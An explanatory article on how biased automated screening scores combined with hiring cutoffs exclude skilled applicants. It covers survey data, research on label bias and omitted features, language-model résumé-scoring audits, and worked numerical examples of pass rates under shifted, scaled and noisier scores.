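# How a Threshold on a Biased Screening Score Hides Skilled Job Applicants

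## Scores, thresholds and the stages of hiring

Automated applicant screening is the use of software to score, sort or filter job applications before anyone at the employer has assessed the applicants. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces applicant testing back to the Chinese civil service examinations. Cognitive and personality tests spread through Western industry after the Second World War. Because software can score applications at little cost, an employer can now score every one it receives and interview only the few applicants who score highest.

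How well this arrangement works depends on the score's accuracy. If the score rates one group of applicants lower than their ability warrants, skilled people in that group fall below the cutoff, nobody tests them, and the employer has no record of their ability. Whether an employer could discover this error depends on the order of hiring decisions and the records each one produces.

### From application to performance record

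Raghavan and colleagues divide hiring into four stages: sourcing, which builds a pool of applicants; screening, which picks the ones to interview; interviewing; and selection. For example, an applicant for a data analyst's post at a large company fills in a form on the company's website and uploads a résumé. Software extracts the qualifications, job titles and dates, then computes a score or checks the application against a list of requirements. Applications below the cutoff go no further. A recruiter skims the rest and invites some applicants to an interview or a work test. A few receive offers, and those who accept eventually build a performance record of ratings, results and promotions.

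The interview or work test is usually the first stage that measures skill, because the applicant has to do something resembling the job. Earlier stages rely on descriptions of the applicant, such as where they studied, who employed them and which words appear on their résumé, although an employer that opens with a coding exercise measures some skill from the start. Interviews are also fallible. The performance record comes closest to measuring what the employer cares about, but it exists only for people who got the job.

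*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) examines 88,666 applications for analyst and consulting jobs at one Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company received about 200 applications per opening. It rejected 95% of them at résumé review, and 90% of its interviews ended without a hire. Of 200 applicants, about ten could show an interviewer how they would tackle a business problem or a data question, and one was hired. The company had no evidence of the other 190 applicants' skill beyond their applications. Human recruiters reviewed the résumés, so software did not cause the high rejection rate.

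### Terms and basic statistics

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True skill | How well an applicant would do the job if hired; nobody observes it directly at the screening stage | How accurate an analyst's forecasts would be after a year in the post |
| Proxy score | A number computed from a résumé, game, test or interview that stands in for true skill | A résumé scores 71 out of 100 for its match with the job description |
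| Threshold | The score below which the employer considers an applicant no further | Only applicants with 65 or more go on to an interview |
| Pass rate | The share of a group's applicants who clear the threshold | Of 1,000 women who apply, 100 score 65 or more: 10% |
| True positive rate | The share of a group's skilled applicants who clear the threshold | Of those 1,000 women, 200 would do the job well, and 60 of the 200 score 65 or more: 30% |
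| Group-dependent bias | A difference in how the score relates to true skill from one group to another | Among equally good analysts, those with a career break score five points lower |

An employer can calculate a pass rate from its own files by counting applications and passes. To calculate the true positive rate, it would need to know how many of the 1,000 applicants were skilled. The files don't include that number because the employer assessed only the people who passed, a problem known as selective labels.

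Describing bias exactly requires some statistics. The mean is the average, and the standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from it. If five applicants score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 14. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of applicants score within one standard deviation of the mean, and about one in six scores more than one standard deviation above it.

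Noise is the part of a score that has nothing to do with skill. An applicant might score 62 on a test one morning and 57 on the same test the next, with no change in skill. Noise raises some people's scores and lowers others', so it tends to cancel out in the average of a large group. A shift that takes five points off every member's score remains in the average, however large the group. A score that is noisier for one group than for another also has group-dependent bias, even if the noisier group's average is right.

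Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the correlation between score and skill is 0, fitting a straight line to the scores does not help predict skill. If it is 1, plotting score against skill puts every applicant exactly on a rising line. If a score is skill plus independent noise, and the noise varies as much as skill does, the correlation is about 0.71. A score can correlate highly with skill and still be biased, because subtracting five points from everyone in one group leaves the correlation within that group unchanged.

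### Kinds of screen, and how common they are

In the simplest kind of screening, a recruiter specifies a degree, a licence or a minimum number of years' experience, and software removes every application that lacks it. Résumé matching instead uses a model to compare a résumé with the job description, or with the records of earlier applicants, and score how well it fits.

Other products require new material from the applicant. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019, many of which sold more than one kind. Eleven sold questionnaires, six analysed video interviews and six, including pymetrics, sold games. The most recent addition is scoring by a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Such a model can compare a résumé with the employer's criteria, reorder a shortlist and give reasons for the order.

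Hiring systems have mostly added the newer methods to the older ones. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review with searches up to September 2026, find that working systems still use keyword search, hard filters and human review alongside language models and agents. Agents are programs that carry out several steps of a recruiter's work on their own. The parts often come from different companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe screens that combine one vendor's résumé parser with another's ranking model and a threshold that the employer sets. An employer with such a system may struggle to tell which part turned a given applicant away.

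Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary widely, largely because surveys differ in their questions and respondents. In December 2025 SHRM, the US association for human resources (HR) professionals, found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR. AI screening is less common. According to SHRM's 2026 field manual for employers, 16% of HR professionals use AI that reads and ranks incoming applications, and 11% use tools that score how well candidates fit jobs.

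An earlier SHRM survey, from February 2025, suggests that about 10% of organisations were screening résumés with AI. It reported that 43% of organisations used AI in HR, and gave figures of 51% for recruiting and 44% for screening résumés. The 51% cannot be a share of all organisations if only 43% used AI in HR, so each percentage is most likely a share of the group before it.

Hiring managers report far more AI use than HR staff do. In a 2026 poll of 1,000 hiring managers for Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). In another survey, 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a person reviews them (WICPA, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026). HR staff are probably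 better placed to know what their software does, so SHRM's lower figures deserve more weight, although SHRM did not adjust its sample to represent US employers. The share of applicants who face an AI screen is probably higher than the share of employers who use one, because large employers adopt AI more often and receive more applications.

### The "hidden workers" survey

Plain filters are much more common than AI, and the best-known figures on them predate the current tools. In January and February 2020, Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Fuller, Raman and colleagues published the results in *Hidden Workers* in September 2021. About 63% of the employers used a recruiting management system, the report's name for software that helps recruiters find, score and schedule candidates. The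 share was 75% in the United States, 58% in the United Kingdom and 54% in Germany.

Among the users, 94% filtered or ranked applicants with the system for middle-skills jobs, which typically call for some training but no four-year degree, and 92% did so for high-skills jobs. Each figure is equivalent to nearly 60% of all employers surveyed. Li and colleagues quote the 94% as a share of all respondents, which cannot be right because only 63% of respondents used the system.

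Fuller and colleagues use "hidden workers" to mean people who want a job, or more hours, but whom hiring processes keep out of employers' sight, including carers, veterans, immigrants, people with disabilities and people who have been in prison. One common filter excludes applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history. For middle-skills jobs, 48% of the employers who answered the question used this filter. The software cannot distinguish a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting from a gap with any other cause.

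The survey then asked executives whether their own hiring system filtered out people "who could successfully perform the job" but did not fit the exact criteria in the job description. For high-skills jobs, 88% said yes, and for middle-skills jobs, 94% did. Only employers with a recruiting management system answered, and "yes" included "yes, sometimes", so the percentages combine executives who suspected that their system occasionally rejected a good applicant with those who thought it did so every day. The survey did not test any of the rejected applicants, so it shows how widely employers suspected their filters of error but not how many skilled people the filters rejected.

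Executives in the same survey also compared hidden workers with hires from traditional sources on six measures, including productivity and attendance. At companies that had hired more than 40 hidden workers in the past year, about 60% of executives rated them better. At companies that had hired none, 30% to 35% did, presumably from general impression. The favourable ratings at companies that had hired hidden workers may reflect experience, but only with people who got through a hiring process.

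### When a ranking works as a cutoff

Some tools reject every applicant who scores below a threshold. If the employer sets it at 65, the tool rejects an applicant with 64. Other tools only rank applications and leave the decision to a recruiter, which sounds much safer for the applicant at the bottom of the list.

Ranking applicants by score is safer with 20 applications than with 2,000, because a recruiter can read all 20. Li and colleagues cite a study of software-engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that pace, 2,000 applications would take more than 17 hours, and a recruiter who needs ten people to interview has little reason to read past the first hundred. Nobody opens the application in 900th place, even though the software has not rejected it. In effect, the threshold is the score of the last application the recruiter reads. No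 one chose that score, and it varies between vacancies with the number and strength of the applicants.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Keystone Law, 2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely to be relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers regarded their tools as support for human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Thirty employers are too few for a national estimate, but enough to show that an employer's description of a tool as "decision support" does not establish whether a person or the tool makes the decision.

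### Why employers use cutoffs at all

Employers set thresholds because they cannot assess everyone who applies. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports an average of 140 applications per vacancy for UK graduate jobs, up from the 38 that the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) recorded in 2002/3. Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025) reports that 155 large companies recruited just over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, so fewer than 2% of applications led to a job. If two employees interviewed each of 140 applicants for an hour, filling one vacancy would take 280 hours of staff time. The regulator, the ICO, also accepts the case for automation. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) lists the quick and consistent handling of large numbers of applications among the benefits.

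In a simple model by Li and colleagues, a successful hire is worth 1 and an interview costs *c* in the same units. If an applicant has a probability *p* of being hired once interviewed, the interview is worth *p* − *c* on average, so the employer should interview whenever *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.10, that means interviewing everyone with a better than 10% chance. A threshold is therefore a sensible rule, provided that the score gives the right *p* for every applicant. Suppose the score is 0.06 for members of one group whose real chance is 0.15. The employer then turns away people it would have wanted to interview, and its accounts show only the money it saved on interviews.

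## How a score comes to rate equal skill unequally

A screening score can rate one group lower than its members' skill warrants even if the software never receives anyone's sex, race or age. The model may have learned from past decisions or ratings that were unfair to the group, which is called label bias. It may lack facts that matter for the job and use signs of group membership in their place. Or it may measure skill less precisely for people whose schools and careers were rare in its training data. One tool can have all three faults.

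### Learning from biased labels

A scoring model learns from earlier applicants' résumés, each paired with an outcome called the label, such as whether the employer hired the applicant or how a manager later rated them. The model finds the combination of résumé features that best predicts the label and uses it to score new applicants. If managers rated women five points too low, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will also score women five points too low.

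In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés. They note that reviews are often too low for some demographic groups and a less reliable guide to those employees' quality. The company tests the model for fairness by comparing its predictions with reviews held back from training. Because those reviews are subject to the same errors, a model that reproduces the errors can pass.

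Recruitment platforms often train their models on clicks, applications and replies. Zhao and Wei point out that these labels mix exposure, preference and qualification. A recruiter who never contacted a candidate may have thought them unsuitable, or may not have scrolled far enough to see them. A model trained on contacts treats both cases as evidence of a poor fit.

Leaving group membership out of the inputs does not solve the problem, because other features reveal that membership. A résumé may mention a women's football team or a degree from 1989. Its wording can also be a clue, and *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers infer gender from implicit signals.

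A college named on a résumé can reveal the applicant's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, listing membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). That line alone biased language models' interview decisions. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap between the two groups shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, so race probably accounted for much of it.

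### An experiment with injected bias

Nobody knows the correct labels in real hiring data, so nobody can measure how much of the labels' bias a model has learned. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* by adding a known amount of bias to real evaluations. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions stands in for hiring here because both involve judging written applications, and a model can learn from those judgements. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. Most scores fell between 10 and 17.

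The researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth. To create biased labels, they added a random amount, averaging *b* points, to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, the labels rated men five points higher, on average, than equally good women, an extreme bias, since most scores lie within seven points of each other.

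Next the researchers turned each application's documents into text embeddings, about 1,000 numbers in total that represent what the text contains. They left out gender and other explicit demographic data. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict the biased labels. This method gives each number a weight and discourages large weights.

To measure the model's bias, they used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. They proved that, for a model that predicts the biased labels as well as its inputs allow:

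model's bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × (rise in the probability that the applicant is a man)

The baseline is the bias the model would have with accurate labels. 2*b* is the gap the biased labels create between men and women. The final term measures how strongly the features reveal gender, and equals the probability that an applicant is male given the male version's features, minus the same probability given the female version's.

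The formula works because a model without access to gender can still estimate it. Suppose *b* is 1, so the labels overrate men by one point on average and underrate women by one point. If an application's features imply a 95% chance that the applicant is a man, the best prediction of the label's error is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1, or +0.9 points. If they imply a 5% chance, the best prediction is −0.9 points. The two versions therefore differ by 1.8 points, almost the full two-point gap in the labels. If the features were unrelated to gender, the labels' bias would not add to the difference between the versions.

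In the experiment, the features almost completely revealed an applicant's gender. Switching an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 91.2 percentage points. A model that predicted gender from the embeddings reached an AUC of 99.6%, which means that, given a random man and a random woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measured bias matched the formula almost exactly.

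They then simulated a programme that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, reaching about zero when *b* was 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class fell too, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

Deleting names, pronouns and other obvious cues before computing the embeddings helped only partly, because a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2%.

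### When group signals stand in for missing facts

Even with accurate labels, the model in this experiment scored the female version of an application higher than the male version, a baseline bias of −0.67 points. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings left out something that mattered to admissions officers and was more common among women.

Public service is their example of such a feature. Suppose officers value it, women have done more of it, and the embeddings do not capture it. Women's true scores will then be higher than the captured features predict, and the regression will attribute the difference to whichever of those features mark an applicant as female. As a result, the predicted score will be too high for a woman with no public service and too low for a man with ten years of it.

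For a linear model, the researchers show that the bias is a sum over features, where each feature contributes its change between the male and female versions multiplied by the model's weight on it. A feature therefore adds to the bias only if it shifts with gender and helps predict the label. When they gave the model a broader set of features, including more detail on academic performance, the baseline bias almost disappeared. This suggests that the bias came from the embeddings and that the officers had not favoured women.

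When a model lacks a relevant feature, its average score for a group can be correct while its scores for individuals are wrong. Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women applying for a network engineer's job have restored a network after a major failure, but the software does not extract that experience from their résumés. A model trained on accurate performance ratings will score men higher on average, in line with the ratings. But it will also score women who have the experience below men who have the same experience, and some of those women may fall below the cutoff.

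Omitted features can also conceal label bias. In the master's programme data the two effects work in opposite directions, and according to the formula they cancel when *b* is about 0.37. Comparing male and female versions would then show no bias, even though the labels would favour men by about three quarters of a point.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model could have either cause. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Its models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more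 common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

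The usual explanation is that Amazon's hiring had favoured men and the models copied it. Isley and colleagues also gave that explanation in an earlier version of their paper. In the May 2026 version, they add that models lacking job-relevant facts correlated with gender could have penalised the word "women's" even if Amazon's past decisions had been fair. Some of Dastin's details fit this second explanation. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing particular programming languages, and they often recommended unqualified people. With so little information about skill, they may have relied on vocabulary instead. Biased past hiring and missing information may both have contributed.

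The word "women's" gets a negative weight whether the cause is biased labels or omitted features, so inspecting the model cannot show which is responsible. Telling them apart requires a trustworthy measure of how well people did the job, or the missing facts themselves. An employer needs to know the cause because adding features reduces omitted-feature bias but can help a model trained on biased labels reproduce their bias more faithfully. When Isley and colleagues added text embeddings to detailed admissions criteria, the model predicted the biased labels better, and the true scores worse, than it did with the criteria alone.

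### Rubric embeddings as a remedy

Isley and colleagues propose the detailed criteria as a remedy. They build a new representation of the application that contains only what evaluators consider relevant, instead of trying to remove gender from a rich one. With the programme's admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures: 14 of essay quality, 8 of work history, 39 of the recommendation letters and 335 of academic record. OpenAI's GPT-5 models graded every application on each measure, and a regression predicted the biased labels from the grades. The researchers call the lists of grades rubric embeddings.

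At every level of *b*, the resulting model had almost no bias between male and female versions and selected the class with the most even gender balance and the highest true scores.

Averaging the scores of the male and female versions removes the difference between them by construction, but this method did worse than the rubric model. It admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class. The original embeddings had raised women's scores somewhat, which partly made up for facts the embeddings failed to capture. Averaging removed that increase without adding the missing facts. The researchers did not test another method, which strips out everything that correlates with gender, because it forces the admitted class to have the same gender mix as the applicants even if one group is better qualified.

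Isley and colleagues state three limits of using a rubric. Building a good one takes time and expertise. A rubric also leaves out group membership where using it might be justified, as in some medical predictions. And biased labels can still distort the weights on legitimate criteria. For example, if women do more public service and evaluators underrate women, the model may give public service too little weight.

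That last limit probably matters more in hiring than the experiment suggests. The experiment injected a random amount of bias that did not depend on an application's content, whereas real managers may undervalue particular kinds of experience. The test also favored the rubric, because it treated the officers' scores as the truth and the rubric listed what those officers look for. An employer wants to predict job performance, and the criteria its recruiters name may not predict it.

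### Scores that are noisier for some groups

A score can be noisier for one group than for another when it is based on fewer examples from that group. Suppose the ratings of past employees from any one college have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average rating of 400 past employees from one college then has a typical error of half a point (10 divided by the square root of 400), while the average for a college with only four has a typical error of five points.

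If a tool uses the average performance of a college's few past hires without adjustment, it will score that college's graduates too high or too low largely by chance. A more cautious method, such as ridge regression, pulls the estimate towards the overall average, so graduates of an excellent but unfamiliar college get little credit for having gone there. If members of one group tend to come from many colleges that the employer has rarely hired from, their scores will contain less information about their skill.

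The lower scores that Amazon's hiring tool gave graduates of two women's colleges may be an example. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, presumes that few of the company's engineers had attended these colleges. Having few such résumés to learn from would make the tool's scores less precise, but would not by itself make them consistently lower. Goodman's explanation is that the tool favoured résumés like those in its training data.

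The labels can also be noisy, as Fawkes and colleagues say of performance reviews. If managers know less about some employees' work, their ratings of those employees will depend more on chance, and a model will have more trouble learning which features of those employees' résumés predict success. Résumé parsing can add error too. Software that recognises "project manager" but not the equivalent military title will drop years of relevant experience from some veterans' records.

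Most research on language models compares only average scores or callback rates, so it could miss a score that is noisier for one group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and separated "level bias", a difference in average scores, from "spread bias", a difference in how widely scores vary.

### Language models that score résumés

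An employer can score résumés with a general-purpose language model without training it on the employer's own past decisions. The model still has associations it learned from its original training text and from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers they prefer. Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership.

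The results for gender mostly favour women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, and all five scored women higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Japanese setting, where five models scored female names an average of 0.162 points higher across 2,976 pairs. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

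The effect of race is less consistent. In the experiment that VoxDev describes, most models scored Black men below White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them 0.30 points lower, but it scored Black women highest of all. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated screening with language models that retrieve résumés and also found discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found instead that models slightly favoured non-White candidates as well as women. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias during post-training.

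Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether bias had changed over time. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, differing only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. No later model significantly favoured White or male names. Several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

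The apparent reversal rests on one early model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the evidence on it conflicts. The model favoured women when it scored résumés out of 100 and men when it answered yes or no. The studies also used different résumés and perhaps different versions of the model, so the form of the question may not fully explain the difference. But an employer cannot infer from one test how a model will behave in another setting.

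Karvonen and Marks found the same sensitivity within one study. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models they tested showed very little bias. When the researchers added a real company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

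Tests of newer models find smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after that correction. Being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group effect they measured. *Fragile preferences* likewise found that gender and name preferences were generally weaker than order effects.

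*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant group effect on average scores or ranks for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. But these models' answers vary even when the input does not. When the researchers scored the same 572 CVs seven times, each run dropped an average of 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual top-five shortlists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Variation that large could hide a small bias. JEV, a model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, was much steadier, and the same tests detected group differences of up to 0.37 points out of 100. The largest favoured applicants whose CVs stated an African origin over those whose CVs stated a North American one.

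Age bias is more consistent. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and changed one candidate's name and graduation date. After post-training, every model chose candidates over 45 less often than those under 35, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The penalty was larger after post-training than before it in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. Shifts in race and gender bias were smaller and came largely from a few models.

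Post-training also made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job, and more likely to agree with one another. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. By this measure, 20.1% of older candidates were shut out, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model may therefore do no better with an employer that uses a different model.

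## Whom the threshold removes

In real hiring, nobody knows the true skill of the applicants a cutoff removes. A numerical example avoids this problem because whoever invents the applicants also sets their skill.

Suppose two groups, A and B, apply for the same job. In both groups true skill follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an applicant of skill 2 is better than about 98% of the others. Each applicant's score is their skill plus noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75. Members of group B also lose 0.5 points. Applicants who score 1.0 or more go on to an interview.

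*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, presents a model in which both the deduction and the noise can differ between groups. The example is a simple case of that model. It gives the groups the same skill to isolate the effect of the score, but real groups of applicants may also differ in skill.

### Who passes

The variances (squared standard deviations) of skill and noise add up to 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625, so each group's scores have a standard deviation of √1.5625 = 1.25. Group A's scores have mean 0, which puts the cutoff 1.0 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 standard deviations above their mean. On a bell curve, 21.2% of scores lie above that point, so 21.2% of the group passes. Group B's scores have mean −0.5, so the cutoff is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, and 11.5% of the group passes.

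An applicant of skill 2 in group A fails only if noise lowers their score by more than 1 point, and passes 90.9% of the time. An equally skilled applicant in group B fails if noise lowers their score by more than 0.5 points, and passes 74.8% of the time. The difference is 16.1 percentage points. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) calls this kind of difference between equally skilled people in different groups the individual fairness gap.

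If "skilled" means a skill of at least 1, each group has about 159 skilled people per 1,000 applicants. In group A, 115 of them pass, a true positive rate of 72%. In group B, 79 pass, or 50%. Noise alone causes the cutoff to remove 44 skilled people in group A. The deduction raises the number removed in group B to about 80.

### Why the survivors look better

The people who pass from group B are more skilled, on average, than those who pass from group A. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give the formula:

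mean skill of those who pass = correlation between score and skill × (height of the bell curve at the cutoff ÷ share of the curve above it)

The correlation is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 in both groups. For group A, the height of the curve at 0.8 standard deviations is 0.290 and the share above that point is 0.212, which gives 0.8 × 0.290 ÷ 0.212 = 1.09. For group B, the height at 1.2 standard deviations is 0.194 and the share above is 0.115, which gives 0.8 × 0.194 ÷ 0.115 = 1.35.

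Without the deduction, 212 of every 1,000 applicants in group B would have passed, with a mean skill of 1.09, as in group A. The deduction removes 97 of them, whose mean skill is 0.79. On average, these 97 are much more skilled than applicants overall but less skilled than the full 212, so removing them raises the mean skill of the remaining 115 to 1.35.

Among applicants who score exactly at the cutoff, those in group B are also more skilled on average than those in group A. Skill accounts for 1 ÷ 1.5625, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so an applicant's expected skill is 64% of the distance between their score and their group's average score. In group A, a score of 1.0 is 1.0 above average and implies an expected skill of 0.64. In group B, the same score is 1.5 above average and implies 0.96. An applicant in group B who scores 0.5 gets no interview, even though their expected skill is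 0.64, the same as that of someone in group A who just passes.

The higher average among interviewees does not help the 97 people the deduction removed, and it does not mean the employer has gained. Suppose an interview is worth its cost only when the applicant's expected skill is at least 0.64, which would make 1.0 the right cutoff for group A. The total amount by which interviewees' skill exceeds 0.64 is then about 96 units per 1,000 applicants in group A and 82 in group B. The employer gets less value from group B even though its interviewees from that group are more skilled on average. Lu and Smits make the same point about noise, which can raise the average of those selected while also increasing the total loss from mistaken selections.

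The employer may not notice this loss. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that when competent applicants outnumber places, wrongly rejecting many of them at the first stage may cost the employer almost nothing. Wrongly passing unqualified people is expensive because it wastes interviews. An employer with better information about men can therefore cut its interview costs by rejecting more women, without intending to, and the rejected women bear most of the loss.

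### What a higher cutoff does

As the cutoff rises, the same deduction of 0.5 has a larger effect relative to the number who pass. The table shows the impact ratio, which is group B's pass rate divided by group A's.

| Cutoff | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Ratio | Skill 2 passes, A | Skill 2 passes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 0.69 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 34.5% | 21.2% | 0.61 | 97.7% | 90.9% |
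| 1.0 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 0.54 | 90.9% | 74.8% |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 5.5% | 0.48 | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.0 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.42 | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.31 | 9.1% | 2.3% |

As the cutoff rises from 0 to 2, the difference between the pass rates shrinks from 15.5 percentage points to 3.2, but group B's pass rate falls steadily relative to group A's. Group B's effective cutoff is always 0.4 standard deviations higher than group A's. Near the middle of a bell curve, that extra distance excludes a modest share of the people who would otherwise pass. Further out, the curve thins faster, and the same distance excludes most of them.

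An employer can therefore get a worse ratio without changing its software. If applications double and the employer still interviews the same number of people, the effective cutoff rises. Two employers with the same biased tool may also report quite different ratios because one is more selective.

### Shift, division and extra noise

The deduction in the example is a fixed shift. A model might learn this kind of error from managers who rate every member of a group too low by the same amount. The score could instead count only a fraction of each group member's skill. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, represent this by dividing each member's potential by a number greater than 1. Or the score could be noisier for one group, perhaps because the model was trained on few similar careers.

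The next table shows the effect of each form of bias when applied separately to group B, with the cutoff at 1.0. The fixed shift subtracts 0.5, as before. Division divides skill by 1.5 before adding the usual noise. Extra noise doubles the standard deviation of the noise to 1.5 and subtracts nothing.

| | Group A | B, fixed shift | B, division | B, extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0 passes | 9.1% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 25.2% |
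| Skill 1 passes | 50.0% | 25.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Skill 2 passes | 90.9% | 74.8% | 67.2% | 74.8% |
| Skill 3 passes | 99.6% | 97.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Pass rate | 21.2% | 11.5% | 15.9% | 29.0% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Mean skill of those who pass | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.66 |

A fixed shift mostly hides people whose skill is close to the cutoff. The gap between the groups is widest at a skill of 1.25, where it reaches 26 percentage points. At a skill of 3 it is only about 2 points, because a deduction of 0.5 rarely matters to someone so far above the cutoff.

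Dividing scores hides people further up the skill range, because the penalty grows with skill. Someone of skill 1 loses a third of a point, while someone of skill 3 loses a whole point and then fails 9% of the time. The ratio of pass rates also falls faster as the cutoff rises, from 0.75 at a cutoff of 1 to 0.17 at a cutoff of 3. As Emelianov and colleagues note, division makes little sense for skills below zero, because dividing −3 by 1.5 raises it to −2. That hardly matters in this example, since people with such low skill almost never pass. The problem doesn't arise in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because every applicant's potential is at least 1.

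Extra noise makes an applicant whose skill is above the cutoff, such as 2, more likely to fail the screen, and one whose skill is below it, such as 0, more likely to pass. The loss is greatest at a skill of about 2. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for a college that estimates applicants' skill from noisy information. Highly skilled applicants are less likely to be admitted if they belong to the noisier group, but the gap disappears at the very top, where even a noisy estimate is high enough.

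With the noisy score, group B passes more often than group A, 29.0% against 21.2%, but its skilled members pass less often than group A's. Pass rates alone would therefore be misleading. A shift and extra noise can also offset each other and leave the two groups with equal pass rates.

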